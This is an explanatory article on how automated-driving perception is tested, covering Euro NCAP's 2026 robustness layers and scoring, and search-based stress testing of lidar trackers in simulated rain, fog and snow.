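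A robustness layer is a single controlled change to a standard scenario. A car can score for layers only in scenarios where it earns at least half of the standard-range points, so handling variations well cannot make up for poor basic performance. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes a similar 80/10/10 split for lane-departure tests. Low-speed tests, such as a car pulling away in front of a cyclist, have wider ranges but will not have layers before 2029.

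### From four cases to 77

The test in which the car ahead brakes shows how much the ranges have grown. It used to have four cases, which combined two following distances with two braking strengths at one speed and one point of impact. The new grid combines eleven speeds, from 30 to 130 km/h, with seven impact locations, for 77 combinations.

The impact location is a percentage of the test car's width. At 50%, the car ahead is directly in front. At 0% or 100%, the centre of the car ahead lines up with one edge of the test car, so cars of equal width overlap by half. At −25% or 125%, they overlap by a quarter, and the software has to determine whether the car ahead is in the test car's path.

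The old cases were made up of different following distances and braking strengths, but the grid now fixes both. The two cars drive at the same speed, one second apart, and the car in front always brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Following distance and braking strength now vary only as robustness layers.

Those layers change the test considerably. If the test car does not react, it hits the car ahead after

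√(2 × *v* × *h* / *a*) seconds,

where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *h* the time gap between the cars in seconds and *a* the deceleration of the car in front. The formula holds as long as the car in front is still moving at impact, and it ignores the moment that car needs to reach full braking. The table applies it at 50 km/h.

| Variation | Time until impact | Difference in speed at impact | Result the car needs |
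|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: gap 1 s, braking 4 m/s² | 2.6 s | 38 km/h | – |
| Gap 0.5 s | 1.9 s | 27 km/h | Any colour but red |
| Gap 1.5 s | 3.2 s | 46 km/h | Any colour but red |
| Braking 2 m/s² | 3.7 s | 27 km/h | As good as in the standard test |
| Braking 6 m/s² | 2.2 s | 46 km/h | Any colour but red |

The colours show the speed at impact. From a test speed of 60 km/h, green means no collision, red means an impact above 30 km/h, and yellow, orange and brown cover the speeds in between.

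A shorter gap leaves the system less time but makes an unbraked impact slower, because the cars have less time to build up a difference in speed. Harder braking by the car in front leaves less time and also makes the impact faster. The layers therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from easy to hard, and passing with one is weak evidence that the system will pass with the others.

### Carmakers' predictions and random checks

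The laboratory drives only a few of the 77 combinations. Before testing starts, the carmaker predicts a colour for each one, either from simulations or as its own claim. Euro NCAP then draws three combinations at random from the standard range and two from the extended range, leaving out those the carmaker has predicted as red. The laboratory doesn't normally drive cases in which the car ahead is travelling at more than 100 km/h. The carmaker supplies simulations or its own track data for those.

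The scoring discourages exaggeration. When a carmaker simply claims its results, it keeps all its standard-range points if all three checks match and 67% if two match, but none if only one does. Suppose it wrongly claims a share *f* of the combinations as green when the car would score red. Treating the three draws as independent, it can expect to keep

(1 − *f*)³ + ⅔ × 3*f*(1 − *f*)² = (1 − *f*)²(1 + *f*)

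of the points. An honest carmaker with the same car would get 1 − *f*. If a fifth of the claims are false, the exaggerating carmaker can expect about 77% of the points and the honest one gets 80%. For predictions based on simulation, one match out of three still earns 33%, so on average exaggeration neither gains nor loses anything.

The random draw is probably the scheme's best defence against tuning to the test. A carmaker that doesn't know which five combinations the laboratory will drive has to make the system work across the range, which is what the test is meant to encourage.

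For each scenario, Euro NCAP draws one layer from those that the laboratory can test and for which the carmaker has claimed a result. The laboratory then runs all the standard-range checks with that layer in place. If the car does worse than the layer allows, it loses credit for the layer in that scenario, and the laboratory repeats the check without the layer. A first false claim therefore loses the carmaker only points that the car had not earned. If the car fails the same layer again with the same kind of target, such as pedestrians, it loses credit for that layer in every scenario with that target.

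Most layers never enter the draw. The last column below is calculated from the points and the number of layers in each scenario.

| Layers | How Euro NCAP checks them | Share of robustness points |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's steering and pedal use; the target's speed, acceleration, starting position and heading | Track test of one layer, drawn at random | About 30% |
| Darkness, oncoming headlamps, roadside clutter, changed obstructions | Carmaker's data; a track test only if Euro NCAP's secretariat requests it | About 20% |
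| Other types of target, changed appearance, bad weather, low sun | Carmaker's data | About 50% |

The first row contains the layers that Euro NCAP calls "Decision & Control", and the other two rows contain its perception layers. These proportions are the reverse of what a perception test needs, because laboratories routinely check the layers meant to challenge the car's decisions rather than its perception.

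One of the control layers tests the car without the robots that normally steer it and hold its speed. A human takes over the steering 4 seconds before the expected impact, drives naturally and avoids concentrating on the target, for example by looking at a phone. Because human driving varies, the laboratory compares the result with the closest combination in the grid. Using a human driver makes the test somewhat less repeatable, but it shows whether ordinary steering delays the system's response.

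### A street-light pole beside the pedestrian

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), also called Technical Bulletin CA 002, gives the measurements for each layer. One layer adds a street-light pole to a daytime test in which an adult dummy walks out from the kerb.

The dummy starts 4 metres from the centreline of the car's path, speeds up over the first metre and then walks at 5 km/h. If the car doesn't brake, it hits the dummy at a point a quarter of the way across the car's front, measured from the kerb side. The pole is 23 centimetres thick and stands 2.5 metres from the centreline, and the car passes it 1 to 1.5 metres before reaching the dummy's path. Everything else is the same as in the standard test.

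A thin pole could matter because it can hide part of the dummy shortly before impact. For a car 1.8 metres wide, travelling at 50 km/h with its camera on the centreline, the pole lines up with the dummy when the dummy is about 2.6 metres from the centreline, roughly 1.6 seconds before impact. The pole never hides the dummy completely because it is narrower. But if the dummy measures half a metre from front to back, the pole covers part of it for about half a second, until 1.3 seconds before impact.

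The car needs about 11 metres to stop from 50 km/h on the track's high-friction surface, a distance it would cover in 0.8 seconds without braking. The software therefore has about half a second to start full braking after the dummy is fully visible again. A system that kept tracking the dummy past the pole would lose no time, but it might brake too late if it lost track of the dummy and had to detect it again.

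The pass rule is lenient, since a car passes with any colour except red. The pedestrian crossing tests use the same colour bands as the tests with cars. A car that approached at 60 km/h and hit the dummy at 30 km/h would pass, whereas the US braking standard will not allow any contact.

The pole's thickness comes from the crash research. Petersson and colleagues found posts at 115 of the 140 sites and sorted them into three sizes: about 23 centimetres thick for street lights, 12 for traffic lights and 7 for road signs. The number of sites with posts is good evidence that a test without them is unrealistic. It is not good evidence that posts contribute to crashes, because most streets have posts and the researchers did not compare the crash sites with similar places where nobody was hit.

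CA 002 has eight other clutter layouts for the same crossing, including parked bicycles, a row of bollards, a bin and a second pedestrian standing still. In a night layer, an oncoming car is stopped in the next lane, 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the dummy's path, with its headlamps on low beam. A dummy running from the far side passes directly in front of the lights.

Every layout includes a pedestrian as well as clutter, so a system that braked for every pole would pass them all. Petersson and colleagues acknowledge that new clutter tests need to consider false alarms.

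### Three short clips of rain

For bad weather, low sun and changes in a target's appearance, carmakers submit evidence from their own driving. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (Technical Bulletin CA 003, 2026) requires at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each condition and each type of road user, showing that the system classified the road user correctly. The carmaker also declares that the car's strategy for avoiding a collision does not change in these conditions.

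The template has fields for the distance driven, the detection rate and the rate of false braking, but carmakers may leave some blank, including figures they consider commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP sets no minimum detection rate. It accepts some loss of performance if the function remains at least partly available and the carmaker can justify the loss with evidence. Euro NCAP says it aims to judge whether the carmaker made reasonable efforts to validate the system.

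This is not a rule-based stress test by the definition used for the fog example, because it specifies no rain intensity, fog visibility or numerical pass rule. Three successes would be weak evidence even with randomly chosen clips, just as three clean runs are for a driving agent. Carmakers choose the clips themselves, so the clips show that the system can classify a pedestrian in rain, but not how often it does or whether the car would brake in time.

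A test of reflective clothing would belong in the appearance layer. Euro NCAP's working draft listed reflective and dark clothing as possible variations in every pedestrian scenario. In the final scheme, a carmaker can satisfy this layer with clips of pedestrians in other clothes, so a car that failed to brake for reflective strips could still earn the points.

There is a technical reason for not testing clothing on a track. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, point out that manufacturers train sensors to recognise real people, while tracks use artificial targets. If a camera fails to recognise a dummy in unusual clothes, the dummy may be at fault. This is a fair reason for caution, but testers can check whether another car recognises the same dummy in the same clothes, as the Subaru did in the IIHS tests. If it does, the dummy is at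 least recognisable.

### What changed the results of four cars

Palao and colleagues also report the exploratory tests behind the scheme, on four unnamed cars. The two baseline scenes were an adult dummy running across from the far side and a stationary car ahead. The testers made 20 changes to them. They added speed bumps, traffic cones or a parked car, dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, turned the target car to face another way, and made the test car weave by 20 or 40 centimetres. For each change, they recorded whether performance fell in none of the runs, fewer than half, more than half or all.

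Cars that did well at baseline generally still did well when speed or impact location changed moderately, but they did worse when the change left them less time to react. In the test where a child steps out from behind parked cars, for instance, moving the impact location from the middle of a 1.8-metre-wide car to a quarter of the way across shortens the child's walk before impact by 45 centimetres. If the child walks at 5 km/h, the car has about a third of a second less to react. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.5 metres in that time.

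Some cars that scored highly at baseline braked much less when cones stood along their path, a car was parked at the near side or the pedestrian was partly hidden. A human driver would hardly notice these changes. This result is the strongest support for Euro NCAP's decision to add variation, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because Palao and colleagues do not report the number of runs or the speeds at impact.

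Palao and colleagues also report that changes in the target's speed, heading or starting position did greater harm more often than changes meant to challenge perception. The evidence for this is thin. They refer readers to Petersson and colleagues for details, but that paper leaves out the project's track tests of three systems. The categories are also inconsistent. Turning the target car counted as a perception change in the exploratory tests, but the target's heading is a control layer in the final scheme. Reclassifying such results could alter the comparison. Palao and colleagues say it is too early for strong conclusions about which kind of change matters more.

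How pedestrians really move is a better reason to vary the dummy's motion. Petersson and colleagues recorded people at a crossing in Stockholm and found that they sped up just before stepping onto the road. At a site in Norway, many cut across at an angle. In reconstructed German crashes, pedestrians moved at about 7 km/h on average, compared with 5 km/h for the walking dummy. Euro NCAP's layers raise the dummy's speed to 8 km/h, turn its path by up to 20 degrees or start it a quarter closer to the impact point, so they cover much of what the researchers observed.

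### The same layers, measured at the sensors

Perez and colleagues tested one production camera and one long-range radar on a track, with and without the layers. They compared the positions the sensors reported with satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres. This component-level test shows which layers make the target harder to detect, regardless of how the car responds.

Darkness had by far the largest effect. The camera detected vehicles much less often and misjudged their distance and speed more, while the radar, which does not depend on visible light, was barely affected. Turning the target also made the camera miss it more often at 100 to 150 metres. Turning the target belongs to a layer meant to test control, so a failure on that layer can still start with perception. Palao and colleagues reply that distinguishing perception failures from control failures is of little use to car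 buyers, who need to know only whether the car avoids a crash. That is true of buyers, but an engineer fixing the failure needs to know whether it began in perception or control.

The random checks have a gap because laboratories test the darkness layer, which harmed the camera most, only on request. This layer applies to scenarios that Euro NCAP normally runs only by day. Pedestrians are better covered, because half of the standard-range points for pedestrian crossings already come from night tests with street lighting.

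Perez and colleagues' results are too limited to support their conclusion that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. They tested neither weather nor appearance, though they expect both to affect perception significantly. In most of the tests with a car crossing at a junction, neither sensor detected the target early enough to show whether a layer made any difference.

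### How little the layers count

A car that failed every layer could still score 54 of the 60 points for frontal collisions. Palao and colleagues accept that a car with limited robustness can still reach a moderate to good rating.

Each layer counts for very little of the score. The braking-lead-car test has nine applicable layers that share 0.2 points, or about 0.02 each. The walking-adult test has ten that share 0.125 points, so the layer that includes the street-light pole is worth 0.0125 points out of 60. Bad weather, which covers rain, fog, and dirt, ice or moisture, is worth about 0.75 points across all the frontal scenarios.

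Carmakers would gain little by tuning their cars to individual tests on the new list, even though Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2025) gave them an earlier version before the scheme began. A carmaker could train its software on a 23-centimetre pole 2.5 metres from the centreline, but hardly anyone would do so for an eightieth of a point, especially when a laboratory will probably never put up the pole. But such a small reward gives carmakers just as little reason to make their cars cope with poles in general.

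The wider ranges, which carry 90% of the points, should have more influence than the layers. The laboratory may drive almost any five of 77 combinations of speed and position, and tuning a system to all 77 is close to making it work properly. In *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real-world testing*, Smy reports that Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, claims more flexible testing will prevent carmakers from engineering cars to a narrow set of targets. That is a reasonable expectation for speed and impact location, but too optimistic for weather, lighting and clothing, where carmakers choose their own evidence.

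### Repeatability, cost and the plan for 2029

Euro NCAP is starting small mainly because laboratories have to get the same result from the same car. In a standard pedestrian test, the car must stay within 5 centimetres of its intended line and the dummy within 0.2 km/h of its intended speed. A laboratory can place a pole that precisely, but it cannot reproduce the same rain. If two laboratories tested cars in different showers, one car could get a better rating because of the weather.

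Chance already plays a part, because the draw may give one car gentler braking by the car ahead and another a shorter gap. Giving the layers little weight limits how much chance can affect a rating, which is a good reason for a small weight while the layers differ so much in difficulty. It doesn't justify awarding half of the robustness points on evidence that no laboratory checks.

The number of track runs is the other constraint. If a carmaker claims results in every scenario, the frontal tests alone need about 130 runs. Driving each applicable layer once in each scenario would add 177 more, and Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, so that much testing is unrealistic. But the draw could include darkness and roadside clutter, which laboratories can already set up. This would close part of the gap without adding runs, because each scenario would still get only one layer.

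The current tests also never combine layers, although a dark street with a pole and a fast-walking pedestrian is an ordinary situation. Changing one factor at a time makes a failure easier to explain but misses failures that occur only when two factors change together. Pairwise testing could cover those combinations with far fewer runs than a full grid, though still more than Euro NCAP does now.

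Euro NCAP (2025) says it will update its tests every three years. For 2029, Palao and colleagues expect to give robustness more weight, add layers to the low-speed tests and move towards assessing whole ranges of conditions, partly in simulation. They call the reliance on carmakers' data temporary and admit that it means this part of the rating is not fully independent. Simulation could eventually replace some of that data, but Petersson and colleagues warn that it needs sensor models that behave enough like real cameras and radars, and these models are still in development.

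Many cars in showrooms will have pre-2026 ratings for some time. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* reports a record number of assessments that year and attributes this partly to the announcement of the tighter 2026 tests. Unlike a car rated in 2026, a car rated in 2025 did not have to pass the wider ranges or any of the layers.

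## Searching for failures in rain, fog and snow on lidar

Testers usually simulate the effect of rain on lidar because laboratories can't repeat a rain shower. They usually test fixed levels, such as five rainfall rates, and hold each one constant for a whole drive. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) instead had a program search for a moment-by-moment pattern of rain that would make a perception system lose track of another vehicle or mispredict its path.

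### What rain does to a laser pulse

Rain, fog and snow weaken a laser pulse and can send back false echoes. Some reflections become too weak to detect, so points disappear. If a raindrop or snowflake near the sensor reflects more light than the object behind it, the lidar records a point in mid-air instead of one on the object. The remaining points are less accurate because lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, and a weak signal is harder to time.

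Delecki and colleagues simulated these effects with LISA, a program that Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021) describe in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*. It calculates the power that returns from an object as

*ρ* × e<sup>−2*kR*</sup> / *R*²,

where *R* is the distance, *ρ* the share of light the surface reflects and *k* how strongly the weather weakens the beam per metre. The weakest detectable signal is the one that a surface reflecting 90% of the light would return from the lidar's maximum range in clear air.

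LISA also places raindrops at random in the beam and calculates the power each returns. If neither the object nor any drop returns enough power to be detected, it deletes the point. If a drop returns more power than the object, it moves the point to the drop. Otherwise it keeps the point and adds a small random error to the distance.

For example, a lidar with a range of 120 metres might scan a dark car 40 metres away that reflects 12% of the light. In clear air, the returning signal is 20% above the minimum needed for detection. Rain of 30 millimetres an hour removes about 21% of the light over the round trip, which leaves the signal 5% below the minimum, and the point disappears. Points on a car that reflects 20% of the light remain unless a raindrop returns a stronger signal.

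Snow has a similar effect to rain but creates more false points near the sensor. In LISA, fog droplets are too small to create false points, so fog only weakens the beam, which removes all points beyond a certain distance.

Kilic and colleagues compared LISA's simulated rain with real rain using three lidar detectors. One of them, PV-RCNN, scored 64 out of 100 in clear weather, 35 in LISA's rain and 42 in real rain. LISA also exaggerated the drop for the other two, but the comparison is rough because the real rain fell on different scenes. With two other simulators, PV-RCNN scored 57 and 12, so the choice of simulator can matter more than the choice of detector. Retraining the detectors on LISA's rain raised their scores in real rain by 2 to 6 points, which is better evidence for LISA.

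### How the search works

The method is called adaptive stress testing. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to look for likely near-collisions between aircraft fitted with a prototype collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. Both studies tried to cause a dangerous event in a simulator. Delecki and colleagues instead left the recorded traffic unchanged and tried to make the perception system perceive it incorrectly.

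The search replays a recorded drive from the beginning. At each step it picks a disturbance by choosing a seed, a number that fixes all of LISA's random draws. LISA then alters the lidar scan, and the perception system updates its objects and predictions. The run stops at the first failure or at the end of the recording. A tester can reproduce any failure exactly by reusing the same seeds.

Each step earns a reward:

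- 0 if the perception system has failed
- log *p*(*a*) if it has not failed and the drive continues, where *p*(*a*) is the probability of the disturbance *a*
- −*M*, a large penalty, if the drive ends without a failure

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest total belongs to the most probable sequence that causes a failure.

Suppose three mild disturbances with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 make the tracker lose a car. The sequence has a probability of 0.08 and a total reward of −2.5. Another sequence also causes a failure, with one mild disturbance (probability 0.5) and one severe one (probability 0.01). Its probability is 0.005 and its total reward is −5.3, so the search ranks the first sequence higher. A sequence that causes no failure scores far below both, however probable it is.

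The search repeats the drive up to 2,000 times using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried. In the version Lee and colleagues describe, it picks the choice with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × √(log *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the average total reward that followed the choice, *N* the number of visits to that point in the tree, *n* the number of times it has tried the choice, and *c* a constant. The second term is larger for choices it has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling on the first failure it finds.

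Lee and colleagues also make the penalty smaller when a run comes close to failure, which they say can greatly speed up the search. Delecki and colleagues used a fixed penalty, so their search couldn't distinguish a run in which the tracker nearly failed from one in which the rain had no effect.

### Failures in 123 recorded drives

The recordings were 123 clear-weather scenes of 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public driving dataset with a 32-beam lidar. In the perception system, PointPillars detected objects in each scan, AB3DMOT tracked them from scan to scan, and CoverNet predicted their paths.

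Tracking failed if the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. Prediction failed if CoverNet's five most confident paths all ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. Failures that also occurred without rain did not count.

Delecki and colleagues compared the search with randomly chosen rain and with Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), an attack that uses the detector's internal workings to delete the points the detector relies on most.

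| Method | Failures counted | Scenes with a failure | Average observations of the vehicle before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, rain of 20–40 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random, rain of 20–40 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| Search, rain of 5–15 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random, rain of 5–15 mm/h | Tracking and prediction | 22.1% | 13.9 |
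| ISO, no rain | Tracking and prediction | 69.1% | 5.8 |
| Search, rain of 5–15 mm/h | Prediction only | 29.3% | 9.5 |
| Random, rain of 5–15 mm/h | Prediction only | 21.9% | 16.5 |

In heavy rain, the search found failures in about 63 scenes and random choice in 31. The difference was smaller in lighter rain, with 39 scenes for the search and 27 for random choice. The search took 90 minutes per scene and random choice took 60, so random choice could have made 50% more attempts in the same time. ISO found the most failures, but it deleted points in patterns that rain is unlikely to produce.

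A scene counts toward these percentages if any of up to 2,000 attempts caused a failure, so they do not measure how often the system fails in rain. If a tracker failed in one of every 1,000 random runs of a scene, 2,000 runs would produce at least one failure 86% of the time, while one run at each of five fixed rain levels would do so 0.5% of the time.

When the tests counted both tracking and prediction failures, every failure was in tracking, because the system has to track a vehicle before it can predict its path. The tests that counted only prediction failures found subtler errors. In one scene, the test vehicle was waiting at a traffic light while a car to its left pulled away straight ahead. Simulated rain made that car appear to turn right, across the test vehicle's path, which might have caused a real vehicle to brake hard for no reason.

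In a simpler test, the search could only delete points from one chosen car. Deleting just 15 points from the front of the car in a single scan turned its detected heading by almost 180 degrees, and CoverNet predicted that it would drive the opposite way. ISO deleted 112 points over the same sequence and hid the car completely.

In the rain tests, the share of points missing from the failing vehicles is less clear. The published average for the heavy-rain search is 0.04%, or one point in 2,500, and few cars return that many points to a 32-beam lidar. Either most of the failing vehicles lost no points, or the figure should be 4%, which would match the share of points the rain changed in the whole scan.

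### Why a run of mild disturbances matters

A tracker's output depends on earlier scans as well as the current one. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019) present the tracker AB3DMOT in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*. It predicts where each object will be in the next scan by assuming that the object keeps its speed and direction, then matches the object with a detection there. If an object has no match for a set number of scans, AB3DMOT deletes it. According to *Immortal Tracker* (2021), 3D trackers usually decide when to delete an object by counting scans in this way.

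Suppose a tracker deletes an object after three consecutive misses. It would keep a car that the detector misses in 8 of 40 scans (an 80% detection rate) if no two misses are consecutive, but delete a car missed in only three consecutive scans (92.5%). If rain makes the detector miss one scan in ten at random, the chance of three consecutive misses in 40 scans is about 3%. A test at a constant rain level would therefore usually pass, while a search can look specifically for three consecutive misses.

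When missed detections cause the tracker to delete an object, the effects outlast the misses. AB3DMOT lists the object again only after several consecutive detections, and initially sets its speed to zero. A moving car can therefore disappear from the tracker's output and reappear as stationary.

The predicted position can also drift from the true one while detections are missing. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared is 2 metres behind its constant-speed prediction after one second, which is the limit for a tracking failure.

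Even one bad detection can matter if it comes at the wrong moment. When a detection faces nearly the opposite way from its track, AB3DMOT reverses the track's heading to match. This usually corrects mistakes, but it would also explain how losing 15 lidar points in one scan could reverse the predicted path.

Delecki and colleagues did not run their system at constant rain levels, so their study cannot show how many of these failures a fixed list would have missed.

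### The same trackers' problem at fixed levels

In *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five trackers at five fixed levels of simulated rain, fog and snow. Each tracker follows one object from a known starting position. The researchers used LISA to simulate the rain and snow.

Rain lowered the scores, but its level made almost no difference. MBPTrack, the best tracker for cars, scored 73.7 in clear weather and 49.3, 48.3, 46.2, 51.1 and 48.6 at the five rain levels. The fog level mattered more. MBPTrack's score for pedestrians fell from 66.0 in clear weather to 33.6 at the first fog level and 14.0 at the third, then stayed there.

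Part of the sudden drop seen in rain may come from LISA. Its published formula requires a surface 40 metres away to reflect at least 10% of the light to register, even with no rain. LISA would therefore delete a point on a surface at that distance that reflects 5%, although the real lidar recorded it. This can't be the whole explanation, because cars within 10 metres were affected most, and the cut-off removes only very dark points at that range. Running LISA with the rain set to zero would separate the effect of the cut-off from that of the rain. The same control would help with the 2022 results, where the searches in light and heavy rain changed nearly the same share of points, 4.0% and 4.1%.

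Zhao and colleagues also tested trackers on recordings of real snow. MBPTrack scored 60.1 for pedestrians in heavy snow and 29.6 in light snow. The heavy-snow and light-snow recordings showed different streets and people, so the higher score is not evidence that heavier snow helps tracking.

Fixed levels can also hide differences between trackers. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) tested pedestrian trackers on detections with mild, moderate and severe dropouts and unstable boxes. Two trackers were about equally robust by the overall score but produced different paths for individual pedestrians.

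### What a search result depends on

The most probable failure is only as meaningful as the assumed probabilities. In the single-car test, Delecki and colleagues gave every point a 10% chance of disappearing, a value they chose for demonstration. If *n* of a car's *m* points disappear, the probability of that disturbance is

0.1<sup>*n*</sup> × 0.9<sup>*m*−*n*</sup>.

Suppose a car returns 100 points per scan. One sequence causes a failure by deleting 12 points in the first scan. Another leaves the first scan intact and causes a failure by deleting 9 points in the second. With a 10% chance of losing each point, their total rewards are −36.9 and −40.8, so the search selects the first sequence, because an intact scan is improbable. With a 1% chance, the totals are −56.1 and −43.4, and the search selects the second. The failure it identifies as most likely therefore depends on the assumed chance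 of losing a point, even for the same perception system.

The reward also treats disturbances at different moments as independent. This may be roughly true of individual raindrops, but a film of water or a patch of slush on the sensor blocks the same beams in scan after scan. Because the reward would count each blocked scan as a separate unlikely event, the search would tend to avoid such a run, even though this may be one of the more common ways a real lidar fails. Injecting a sensor fault that lasts for the whole drive covers this case better.

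A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. If 2,000 independent random runs produced no failure, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.15%. The tester could not say this after 2,000 searched runs, because the program chose later runs using the results of earlier ones. The light-rain search found no failure in 84 of the 123 scenes, but the tracker may still fail in any of them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that search methods generally cannot prove the absence of failures.

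Searching for failures also makes it harder to compare systems. If each system gets its own search, a lower failure rate may mean a better system or a less successful search. Replaying one system's failures on another favors the second system, because the search selected cases where the first one failed.

A software update raises the same problem. The new version may pass every test the old one failed and still have just as many new failures. With a written suite, anyone can check which conditions it includes, object to gaps and run the same tests after each update. Lee and colleagues partly address the problem for searches by running the old and new versions side by side and rewarding only sequences that make the new one fail.

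### Searching within a written grid

The clearest recent comparison of fixed and searched tests uses cameras. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) edited road photographs to add fog, rain and darkness at nine levels each, which gives 729 combinations. They tested three vehicle detectors with one written pass rule, a score of at least 0.65 on

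F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of vehicles detected correctly, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of missed vehicles.

The search program tests a few combinations and estimates the scores of the rest, assuming that similar weather gives similar scores. It then runs the test predicted to settle the most uncertain pass-or-fail decisions across the grid. The fixed-grid method starts with a coarse grid and fills in the gaps in a set order. With the same number of tests, the search program got 23 of 9,120 decisions wrong, compared with 87 for the fixed grid and 132 for random choice.

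For combinations of three weather factors, the search needed an average of 67.5 tests to reach a set accuracy, compared with 108.25 for the fixed grid. The grid's average is too low because 40 of its 190 runs stopped at the limit of 128 tests before reaching that accuracy.

However, one search method, which traced the boundary from one neighbouring combination to the next, made about twice as many wrong decisions as the fixed grid. It reached the required accuracy in only one of 190 runs because it spent most of its tests on one small stretch of the boundary.

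It is also hard to know when to stop searching. The best search stopped after 69 tests on average, and in 188 of 190 runs its errors were within the set limits when it stopped. In each of the other two runs, only 6 or 13 of the 729 combinations failed, and the search missed one of them. Small regions of failure are the easiest to miss, and a safety tester cannot assume they are harmless.

The study also found that using a different detector's boundary raised the error rate from 0.95% to 34.5%. A short list of hard conditions found by searching one detector is therefore a poor test of another, while a full written grid tests both equally.

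This approach keeps many of the advantages of a written suite, because the levels and the pass rule are public and only the order of the tests depends on the results. But each test applies constant weather to separate photographs, so it would miss failures that depend on a sequence of scans.

### Written rules inside a search

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* runs each simulated drive with and without perception errors, applies a written rule to the difference and uses the result to choose further tests. On a highway, this method found 52 failures per 100 scenarios, compared with 14 when the same components ran without feedback and 12 for the test generator alone. On a roundabout, the figures were 52, 58 and 38, so the feedback did not help there. The simulator has no cameras or lidar, and the tests added errors directly to positions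 and speeds, so the results may not apply to real perception software.

A rule can also discard unrealistic failures. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) used a trained program to drive another car and cause crashes, but counted a crash only if that car had left a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. Combining this rule with a search over starting positions and speeds produced 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained program alone. They sorted about 200 failures per system into around 12 patterns, which engineers can review much more easily. They tested driving decisions, but a similar rule could reject lidar sequences in which the rain changes faster than real rain does.

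In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) start with a fixed test suite. Their tool finds near misses in drives that passed and reruns those moments with small changes to nearby traffic. It exposed 128.7% more failures than choosing the moments at random. The study measured failures by collisions of whole driving systems, so it does not show how many began in perception.

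The search method has also improved since 2022. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that adaptive stress testing tends to return variations on one failure. They instead train a generative model to produce many different likely failures. One of their tests adds errors to a car's estimates of another vehicle's position and speed at a junction, where random errors cause a failure only about once in 5,000 runs. Across this and four other problems, their method covered the range of possible failures better than adaptive stress testing. None of the five used lidar scans, but varied failures would be especially useful for lidar because testers could add each one to the written suite and rerun it on every new version of the software.
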